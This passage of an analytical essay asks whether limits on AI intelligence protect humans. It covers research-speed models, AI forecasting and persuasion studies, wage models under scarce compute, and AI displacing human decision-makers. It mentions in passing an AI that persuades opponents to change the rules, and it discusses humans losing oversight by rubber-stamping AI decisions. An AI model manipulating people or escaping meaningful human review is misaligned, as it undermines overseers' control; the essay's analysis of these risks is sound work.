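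|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tests, most knowledge already in place, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| The same with three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Fast tests, little knowledge in place, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| The same with compulsory delays at ten key steps | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Slow tests, little knowledge in place, nine duds per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
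| The same with compulsory delays at ten key steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Without the delays, a perfect chooser needs 9.4 units of time when tests are fast and 902 when they are slow. The slow searches also had more complicated connections between hypotheses, but the length of the tests explains nearly all of the difference. In this model, no amount of intelligence can reduce the 902 units, which is a good argument against a sudden leap in physical technology.

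But slow tests hold back the ordinary chooser about as much. The better chooser is 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one with slow tests and 8.6 times as fast with fast ones. If one unit of time is a day, the better chooser finishes the slow search in under three years and the ordinary one in 24, which would put the AI 21 years ahead. Luuk's model doesn't include competition, though, and in practice the slower side might reduce that lead by copying the faster side's results.

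The ceiling of 9 comes from the values Luuk chose for β, not from any measurement of people or AI. When he tried a worse chooser, with β at 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100 and the simulated speed-up rose to about 55 in both the fast and the slow search without delays. Intelligence in this model only selects from an existing list of hypotheses, and all the choosers end up with about the same improvements. The model therefore can't represent an AI that discovers something people would never have found.

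In the model, a more intelligent researcher also can't shorten a test, design a better one or run several at once. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his model leaves this out. He replies that researchers would first have to test the new instruments, and that running experiments in parallel gives more results without making any single experiment shorter. He is right about some experiments, such as a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years, which takes five years even if other trials run at the same time.

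Parallel tests could also help the less intelligent side. If one hypothesis in twenty is productive, a test picked by the better chooser succeeds 90.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the ordinary chooser. But if the ordinary chooser runs ten independent tests at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. People with ten times as many laboratories could therefore nearly keep up with a much more intelligent rival. Their extra laboratories protect them in this example, but they could lose those laboratories or rent them out.

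### Positions that are already lost

Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of twelve, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total for each pair of turns to four. If the first player takes one match, for example, the second takes three. The pile falls to eight, then four, then none. A superintelligence that had to go first would lose to a child who knew this strategy, because every move available to it loses.

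The ceiling holds only if the human plays correctly, as in odds chess, but correct play is much easier with twelve matches. A more intelligent player might also refuse to play a game it was bound to lose, or persuade the other side to change the rules. A lost position supports step 2 when humans have the winning position, know how to keep it and can't be drawn into a different contest.

### Chollet's argument from the environment

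François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that the environment limits intelligence in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length and answers it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet says that a mind develops and works as part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that improving one part of this system soon stops helping because other parts become bottlenecks. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and few intellectual challenges, so the same brain could achieve much less than it could now. He adds that if the brain were the main limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power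 over their circumstances, and they don't. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but says this doesn't show that it needs a lot of experience or a long time to get it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human Go players after three days of self-play, although no person could have worked out the game's strategy alone. Yudkowsky also thinks we can learn little about AI from gifted people. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and no one could have predicted from the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans could reach the Moon. He calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still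 kill anyone near it in a heat-resistant suit.

Yudkowsky is right that differences between people are a poor guide to what a different kind of mind could do. His Go example is a weaker answer to the point about environment, because an AI can't practise most work as easily as a game. Yudkowsky himself expects the environment to cancel much of any gain. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who can't do new physics or biology experiments, and suggests their work might speed up only fiftyfold. Those numbers are guesses, but if they are right, the lack of new experiments removes 95% of the gain and still leaves the faster researchers far ahead.

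Chollet's example of the ancient genius also supports his opponents' case. A person with the same brain achieves more today because they have books, tools and other people's knowledge. An AI can use most of these too, so they may raise the limit on what an AI can achieve as well as on what humans can.

### Forecasting

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, as it has at chess. At many others, they say, a large amount of error is unavoidable, and people are already close to that minimum. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their two examples, both of which can be tested. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans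 work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Unavoidable error can leave little room for improvement. Suppose the best possible use of the evidence gives an event a 70% chance, and a human forecaster says 60%. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The human's average error would be 0.22. A forecaster who said 70% would have an average error of 0.21, which is less than 5% lower.

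AI has since caught up with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting website Metaculus runs this seasonal competition, which had hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. In the spring cup, humans had come first and second and an AI third.

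These placings don't show how far ahead the winner was, and luck plays a large part because a cup has only about fifty questions. An AI from the company Preseen came third in spring but was 40th partway through the summer and finished outside the top five. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

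Metaculus also ran a more direct comparison between bots and professional forecasters from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals were still ahead, though the gap had nearly closed. The ten best bots had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so there were too few questions to reliably tell these bots apart. *AI Forecasting in 2026* adds that the team of professionals had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

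The gap in forecasting has closed quickly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites an estimate by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models were about 20% behind superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, and would catch up by mid-2027. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. These agents add software to the language models that the earlier estimate covered, which may explain some of the difference.

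A narrow win in one cup doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human forecasters are near a ceiling. AI should match the best humans whether or not the claim is true, and the 2026 results come from the period when the two are almost level. If the claim is true, AI should then stop improving, so a lead that kept growing over hundreds of questions, against teams of professionals, would refute it. Astral Codex Ten expects the next year or two to settle the matter.

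The best human forecasters do seem much better than ordinary ones. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. This shows that skill can extend how far ahead people can forecast, but not how much further anyone could go. AI also has weaknesses on less familiar questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers still expect it to do worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

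AI forecasts are much faster and cheaper than human ones, even when they are no more accurate. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. One of the AI forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, while hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even if accuracy has a ceiling near human level, AI could reach it on many more questions than people have time to study.

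### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger because it comes from large controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. They didn't know which kind of partner they had. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those after a non-political chat.

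The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For a later study, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
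|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' row uses the AI's result from the study they took part in, while the other rows use its average across all three studies. On average, the AI changed opinions by about 13 points, about 1.5 times as much as the debaters did before coaching. None of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's, so they were not close to the ceiling for this task.

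The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

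This tie is the study's best evidence for a human-level ceiling. At the same length and speed, the AI's arguments were no more persuasive than the best humans'. But an AI doesn't have to write at human speed in an ordinary text conversation, so any ceiling on the quality of its arguments didn't stop it from winning.

The results count against the broader idea behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, that skilled humans are already near the limit of persuasion. They don't directly test the prediction itself, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Agreeing with a policy isn't necessarily against anyone's interests, and people who gave away part of a £1 bonus presumably thought the charity deserved it. Persuading someone to hand over their savings would be a much harder test.

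Other facts limit how far the results apply. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, and people may be more persuasive in person or with someone who trusts them. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced the AI's lead from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

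### Small advantages over many decisions

Step 2 has good support for tasks that people already do almost perfectly, for long-range predictions of chaotic systems, and for contests in which humans hold a winning position and know how to keep it. It has less support for research, because slow experiments delay humans too. The ceiling for forecasting may be near the level of the best humans, while text-based persuasion can improve beyond that level. But a low ceiling protects humans only if small differences in performance have small consequences, and in repeated competition they often have large ones.

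The forecaster who said 60% when the evidence supported 70% looked almost perfect by the error score. But suppose a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 60 cents. It is worth 70 cents on average, so a perfect forecaster can expect a profit of almost 17% on each purchase. Chance decides each result, but its effects largely cancel out over hundreds of similar bets.

The same is true of other decisions. Suppose an AI and a human face the same series of choices, and the AI has a 55% chance of doing better on each one. The AI will do better on most of them about 63% of the time if there are 11 choices, 84% if there are 101, and 99.9% if there are 1,001. If the winner of each round also gains resources for the next, the advantage compounds. A company that grows 2% more than its rival in every round will have grown about seven times as much after 100 rounds.

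In one extreme example, a developer of Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. An average gain of 5% per bet, reinvested each time, would produce that return in about 224 bets. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so luck and selection probably account for part of it. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether the developer could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and others were using similar systems. The environment did limit the AI, as Chollet would expect, but only after it had won most of what was available.

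Repetition helps less when the mistakes are related. An AI that misjudges every decision for the same reason gains nothing from making a thousand of them. An AI with a 55% chance of choosing better in a single very large decision still has a 45% chance of choosing worse, and it has no later decisions in which to recover.

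## Economic competition when computing power is scarce

A person can be worse than AI at every task and still earn a good living if there are too few AIs to do all the work. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others do by taking it, even when others would do it better. Economists have long used this idea to explain why rich and poor countries trade. It is also the best reason to think that a shortage of compute could protect human workers.

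The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), using an example from economics textbooks. An investor called Marc types faster than anyone he could hire, but he employs a secretary anyway because every hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals. Smith argues that compute limits AI in the same way that time limits Marc, and that human brains don't need compute.

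Suppose that AI and human workers would earn these amounts per hour in two kinds of work:

| | Research | Clerical work |
|---|---|---|
| One AI-hour | $1,000 | $60 |
| One human hour | $50 | $30 |

The AI is twenty times as productive as the human in research and twice as productive in clerical work. If it spends an hour on clerical work, it produces $60 and gives up $1,000 of research. A person takes two hours to produce the same $60 but gives up only $100 of research. So as long as every AI-hour is already in use, an office that needs this work done is $900 better off giving it to people.

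At these prices, a human would also rather do research, which pays $50 an hour instead of $30. But if everyone did research, nobody would do the clerical work and its price would rise. Once it had risen by two-thirds, people would earn $50 an hour in either job. An AI could then earn $100 an hour from clerical work, a tenth of what it earns from research. People would do the clerical work and earn more than before, although AI could do it twice as fast.

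Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything. He says only that people could still have well-paid jobs, provided that some limit applies to AI but not to humans. When readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap, he answered that no amount of it would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He reasoned that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so there is always something better for an AI to do than clerical work.

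### What an AI-hour costs

Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but not how much the job pays. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks and still earn far less than they do now.

No employer will keep paying a person more than AI would cost for the same work. In the example, one human hour of clerical work equals half an AI-hour. If an AI-hour rents for $1,000, a clerk can earn at most $500 an hour, so AI would not undercut a clerk who earns $50. If the rent falls to $100, the most a clerk can earn falls to $50, and at $2 it falls to $1. The abilities of the AI and the clerk are the same in all three cases.

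The outcome then depends on the rent, which is set by the least valuable work that AI still does. Suppose there are ten research projects on which an AI-hour would earn $1,000. If only five AIs exist, hiring one costs about $1,000 an hour. If there are ten thousand, nearly all of them have to be used for other work, and nobody will pay $1,000 for one when another is available for less. Smith is right that AI will always have a best use, but the rent will stay high only if demand for AI grows as fast as the supply, and he gives no evidence that it would.

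A September 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, measured the price of a given level of AI ability on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that the price had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $1,000 job would cost $2 in under two and a half years. The newest and best models might still be expensive to rent, but a clerk's wage ceiling depends on the price of the cheapest AI that can do a clerk's work.

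The wage ceiling is already low for some work. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, can replace an hour of expert labour on tasks that models already do reliably. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the cost of a software fix. An engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for the hour it takes, while OpenAI's GPT-5 would use 100,000 to a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, at a cost of $1 to $10. Engineers still earn much more than that because their jobs include other tasks that GPT-5 can't do. Their pay is protected because AI's abilities stop short of human level on those tasks, not because compute is scarce.

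### Restrepo's model of a fully automated economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where wages end up under two assumptions. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of job with a finite amount of compute, though some jobs may take an enormous amount. He also assumes that the supply of compute will grow without limit. It is still finite at any moment, so people have to choose what to use it for.

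In the model, people and compute can both do any kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of one kind of work done, and L and Q are the human labour and compute used for it. α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a mixture of compute and the energy that machines need.

He then distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more and more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. The amount of supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay the same while everything else grows.

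In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, because the human workforce has a fixed size. If a bottleneck job were left entirely to people, it would hold back a growing economy more and more, until the job was worth so much that somebody would use AI for it. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which, as Restrepo points out, doesn't require both sides to specialise. AI need not leave any job entirely to humans, just as a very large country that trades with a small one may still produce everything itself.

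Once AI does all the bottleneck work, people who do the same work as AI earn:

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

A is the value of what one extra unit of compute can produce. This rule set the clerk's wage ceiling at half an AI-hour's rent. People in supplementary jobs that AI has not taken over earn less than their own ceiling, because if they earned more, it would be worth using AI instead.

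Wages in this model stay above zero because compute always has other uses, but they stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income therefore approaches zero as compute grows. Suppose it would take 50 units of compute to replace all human workers. If the economy has 50 units, workers receive half of all income. With 450 units they receive a tenth, and with 4,950 units 1%. Their wages are the same in all three cases, and all the additional income goes to the owners of compute.

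Smith instead suggests that if AI makes people fabulously rich, they may happily pay $300 for a haircut. In Restrepo's model they would do so only if a machine's haircut cost at least as much. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, even though a customer might want a human hairdresser. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care in the world because no human provided it. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), gives sport as a counterexample. People watch sport because the athletes are human, and no amount of compute would replace that. AI sets no ceiling on wages in jobs of this kind, though it's hard to see how most people could earn their living from them.

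### Whether workers come out ahead

Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI and producing things as they used to. If they could produce more there than they add to the economy outside, moving them would increase total output. But the model assumes that the economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

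This argument works only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Smith has the same worry and illustrates it with horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their food was getting cheaper, but they took up city land and human effort that became more valuable in other uses. Their numbers fell steeply after motor vehicles arrived. Similarly, the owners of AI might bid up energy prices until ordinary people couldn't afford food.

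Smith considers this unlikely, partly because governments would probably prevent it and partly because chip factories, rather than energy, are the main reason compute is expensive. The cost of these factories has roughly doubled every four years, while energy prices have changed little. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as an argument for limiting how much land and energy data centres may use. Restrepo adds that AI would help produce more energy and make more land usable. He also says that if AI did drive up the price of land, people would benefit as its owners, but that would do little for workers who rent.

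Another weakness of Restrepo's comparison is that it sets the fully automated economy against one with no useful compute at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's workers already use computers, and that it is unclear whether they would gain from full automation. They cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the value of what they produce, as Restrepo assumes, if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics. Because his result is about total wages, some workers could lose a great deal while others gained.

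Scarce compute makes the transition gentler. If AI could do a job but there isn't enough compute, companies automate the work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. In Restrepo's model, a worker's wages may then fall for a time, but they never drop suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but a job still needs a better algorithm, companies automate the job as soon as somebody finds one. When a worker's last remaining task is automated this way, their wages drop at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

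Thompson and colleagues think compute could stay scarce for a long time. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Improvement in AI chips has slowed less, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as inspecting products. It estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch's thirteenfold annual fall in cost is far faster, but it comes from tests of mathematics, science and games. Nobody has shown that the cost of automating ordinary jobs is falling nearly that fast.

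### When thinking needs hands

Restrepo assumes that machines will learn to do physical work. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu assume that physical work will stay much harder to automate than office work, and they reach almost the opposite conclusion about who receives the income.

Kording argues in *Intelligence saturation* that extra intelligence helps less and less if the physical side of the work stays the same. A baseball player with an infinitely intelligent brain would still miss some balls, because an arm can move only so fast. Similarly, better lesson plans help a teacher, but a class also needs a room and somebody to keep order.

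Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything that people can do remotely. The physical sector covers everything that requires a body on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching. Together they produce total output, Y:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ is the weight of the physical sector. The exponent ρ determines how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − ρ), so the two outputs are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is positive. Each sector uses both workers and capital, and the intelligence sector's capital is AI.

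Kording and Marinescu know of no direct measurement of ρ. They use the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing, about 0.6, reasoning that capital resembles the physical side and labour the intelligent side. This makes ρ about −0.67. They set τ at 0.2. The table shows total output at these values when physical output stays at 1 and intelligence output grows. The last column shows total output for the same growth in intelligence output if the sectors are substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.33.

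| Intelligence output | Total output if complements | Total output if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2 | 423,000 |

If the sectors are complements, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples total output, while raising intelligence from a thousand to a million adds only about 6%. Output can never exceed about 11.2, however fast AI grows. This caps what AI can add to the economy, even if AI's ability has no limit.

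The ceiling also changes who gets paid. The physical sector's share of all income rises from 20% at the start to 96% when intelligence output reaches 1,000, because intelligence has become so plentiful that more of it is worth little. Intelligence loses income share much as agriculture did. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* notes that agriculture once made up most of the economy in many countries, and that its share shrank dramatically as machines took over the work. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income ends up going to compute, whereas here most of it goes to the physical sector, where workers share it with the owners of buildings and machines.

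### What happens to wages on the way

As AI takes over intelligence tasks, displaced workers move into physical jobs, where more competition pushes wages down. But cheap intelligence also makes physical work more productive, which pushes wages up. Kording and Marinescu's main simulation holds the amount of AI constant while AI takes over more tasks. Wages rise at first, then fall as the last intelligence jobs disappear.

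Kording and Marinescu's paper shows that early wage gains don't guarantee later ones, but it is weak evidence that wages will rise and then fall. They chose two of the values, including τ, to illustrate that pattern. If they raise τ from 0.2 to 0.35, wages never fall.

They also ran simulations in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while the amount of AI keeps growing:

| Growth of AI | Relation between the sectors | Wages |
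|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | complements | rise quickly, then level off |
| Doubles every 24 months | complements | rise more slowly, without falling |
| Doubles every 24 months | substitutes | rise, then fall until automation is complete, then grow without limit |

The result depends heavily on how easily virtual products can replace physical ones, as when an online course replaces a classroom. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the main simulation, workers earn more after full automation than before it began, but with an elasticity of 0.9 they earn much less. Easier replacement lowers wages during the transition but raises total output, since more of the economy can then benefit from AI.

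Whether machines can replace the people who do physical work matters even more. Kording and Marinescu assume in their model that machines can't do so profitably. If machines could replace all labour, they say, wages would fall to zero, although by Restrepo's reasoning wages would fall only to the cost of running the machines. Kording and Marinescu think full replacement is unlikely, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, far more slowly than AI prices have fallen.

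A reader of Kording's post replied that robots may mainly lack intelligence. If so, better AI would also speed up robotics, and physical workers would lose their protection soon after office workers did. With good enough AI, a cheap robot arm might do work that an expensive one can't do today. Kording and Marinescu answer a similar point in their paper. If robots take over some physical jobs, the model can treat those jobs as part of the machines' sector, leaving people with whatever is still too expensive to automate. The model still holds in that case, but how well workers are protected depends on how much of that work is left.

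Even under Kording and Marinescu's assumptions, AI takes over the whole intelligence sector. Every worker ends up in physical work, and high wages for nurses and builders don't help an accountant who can't move into those jobs. The model also leaves out the cost of changing jobs, which Kording and Marinescu acknowledge is often substantial. They suggest watching the share of workers in intelligence jobs as an early warning, because in their model automation can't lower wages unless that share falls.

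### How many AI workers there could be

Smith's argument needs AI-hours to be scarce, so it matters how many AIs the world's chips can run. One way to estimate this is to start with a cluster of chips that can train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is about the size of the largest publicly known training run. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs:

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

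If each AI worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, the cluster can run about 58,000 of them. They could work all 168 hours of the week, so they would do the work of about 240,000 people with 40-hour jobs. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*. On these numbers, one of the largest clusters in the world would add less than 0.2% to the American workforce, and comparative advantage would leave people with plenty of work.

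But AI may need much less computing than a brain. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy starts from the text that its models produce. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, and that GPT-5 generated around 19 trillion tokens a day. It then used two ways of converting tokens into workers:

- **Speed of thought.** People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
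- **Finished work.** GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or up to 8 million tokens for a full day's work. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

Epoch combined these into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 400,000 and 300 million. It also calculated that the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers if each needed as much computing power as a brain. Epoch calls this a 500-fold difference, but its published figures differ by a factor of 70.

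Most of the difference comes from how little computing GPT-5 needs per token, which Epoch estimates at 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At a human speed of about eight tokens a second, that is at most 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, 200 times less than the brain estimate. GPT-5 can't do everything a brain can, so the 7 million count as workers only for the tasks it can already do. If human-level AI needs much more computing per token, or many more tokens per task, the same chips would run far fewer workers.

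| Chips | How Epoch or the calculation above counts workers | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster for a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run | computing power of a brain | 58,000 |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | computing power of a brain | about 100,000 |
| The same | tokens and finished tasks | 7 million |
| All AI chips shipped through 2027 | memory needed by leading models | 33 to 171 million at once |
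| The same | memory needed by efficient open models | billions |

The last two rows come from an October 2026 report by Epoch. Epoch estimates that the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run enough AI agents to equal anywhere from a quarter of the American workforce to more than all of it, and far more with smaller and presumably less capable models. These figures count agents running at once rather than full replacements for workers, and the chips will also have other uses, such as training new models.

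### How long the shortage could last

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But supply is growing quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's stock would grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. At Epoch's ratio of chips to brains, 100 million H100s could run a little over 20 million AI workers. Existing chips can also move to new uses. Epoch found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

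Limits on electricity supply and construction may slow the growth of computing power. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow more slowly than its recent rate of fivefold a year, partly because data centres take so long to build. At Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule for chips in early 2025, an AI worker that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use 100 watts if its chips ran at full capacity. But Epoch assumes that chips running models do only 5% to 30% of the work they are capable of. If they still draw full power all the time, 135 million AI workers would need between 45 and 270 gigawatts, the output of 45 to 270 large nuclear reactors. Building that much capacity would take many years, and local opposition has already stopped some data centres in the United States.

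A legal limit on data centres, such as Smith suggests, could make the shortage last longer, but it would limit chips and electricity rather than AI-hours. If better software cut the computing each AI worker needs by two-thirds every year, the cluster that runs 58,000 workers today would run about 1.6 million in three years on the same chips.

AI workers may also ease the shortage of computing power that limits their numbers. By comparative advantage, the first ones go where they are most valuable, and AI research is a likely place. Epoch puts the total staff of the leading AI laboratories at around 10,000, so 58,000 capable AI researchers would greatly enlarge the field, even though they would be a tiny addition to the economy. If they found ways to run AI on less compute, they would reduce the scarcity that keeps human wages up.

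### Copies, ability and who decides

Suppose an AI is far more intelligent than any human, but the world has only enough compute to run 58,000 copies. Most people keep their jobs, and their wages may well rise. Now suppose a different AI stops improving at the level of a competent office worker, but anyone can rent a copy for $2 an hour. If each copy does twice as much as a person, office workers can't earn more than $1 an hour for the same work. The second AI is much less capable, but it does far more damage to human earnings. A limit on the number of copies can protect wages while it lasts, but a limit on ability protects them only in work it stops AI from doing, so it doesn't protect wages if it is set above human level.

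Scarce computing power protects people's jobs better than it protects their authority. Marc's secretary has a secure and well-paid job, but Marc decides which companies to invest in. If AI-hours are scarce and valuable, their owners will want to use them where better decisions are worth the most, which may mean running a company or planning a campaign long before typing letters. In Restrepo's account, AI eventually learns to do all the bottleneck work, which likely includes decision-making, national security and policing, while people may keep hospitality and the arts. He observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a fully automated economy nobody would miss us. People in that economy could still earn more than they do now.

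## When a bounded system displaces human decision-makers

People can lose their say over decisions even if they keep their income. AI displaces human decision-makers when their judgement no longer materially changes the decisions, even if a human still formally signs them. This can happen with one kind of decision, such as who gets a loan, or with nearly every important decision in a society. It doesn't require an AI with unlimited ability, so a limit on self-improvement doesn't rule it out.

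One way to test whether an AI has displaced a human decision-maker is to imagine that its recommendations were approved automatically. If the decisions would stay the same, the person has no influence over them. The test has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. A doctor who approves 99 of an AI's 100 diagnoses still has an important influence if she rejects the one that would have killed a patient. A doctor who would have approved that one too has no influence, even if the AI never makes such a mistake.

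Displacement takes several forms. Sometimes no person is involved, as when a spam filter discards a message. Sometimes a person stays in the process without affecting it, like an official who signs 400 AI-drafted refusals in an eight-hour day and has 72 seconds for each. And sometimes an expert has good judgement and full authority but needs an hour for a decision that has to be made in a second. More time would help the official, but the expert can only set rules in advance or insist on a slower process.

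### Narrow machines and superhuman advisers

A program that trades shares in thousandths of a second may be able to do nothing else, yet no person judges its individual trades. People still choose its strategy and limit its losses, and they can switch it off. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff could stop the program, but did so only after the firm had lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. So anyone who claims that AI has displaced people should specify whether it now makes the individual trades, chooses the strategy, or sets the rules that allow such trading.

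Suppose a court consults an AI that knows the law better than any judge, but the judges still decide the cases. They read its advice, hear objections from both sides and sometimes rule against it. If higher courts overturn most of those rulings, the judges may gradually stop disagreeing with the AI. They would then lose their influence through habit, even though neither the law nor the AI's ability had changed.

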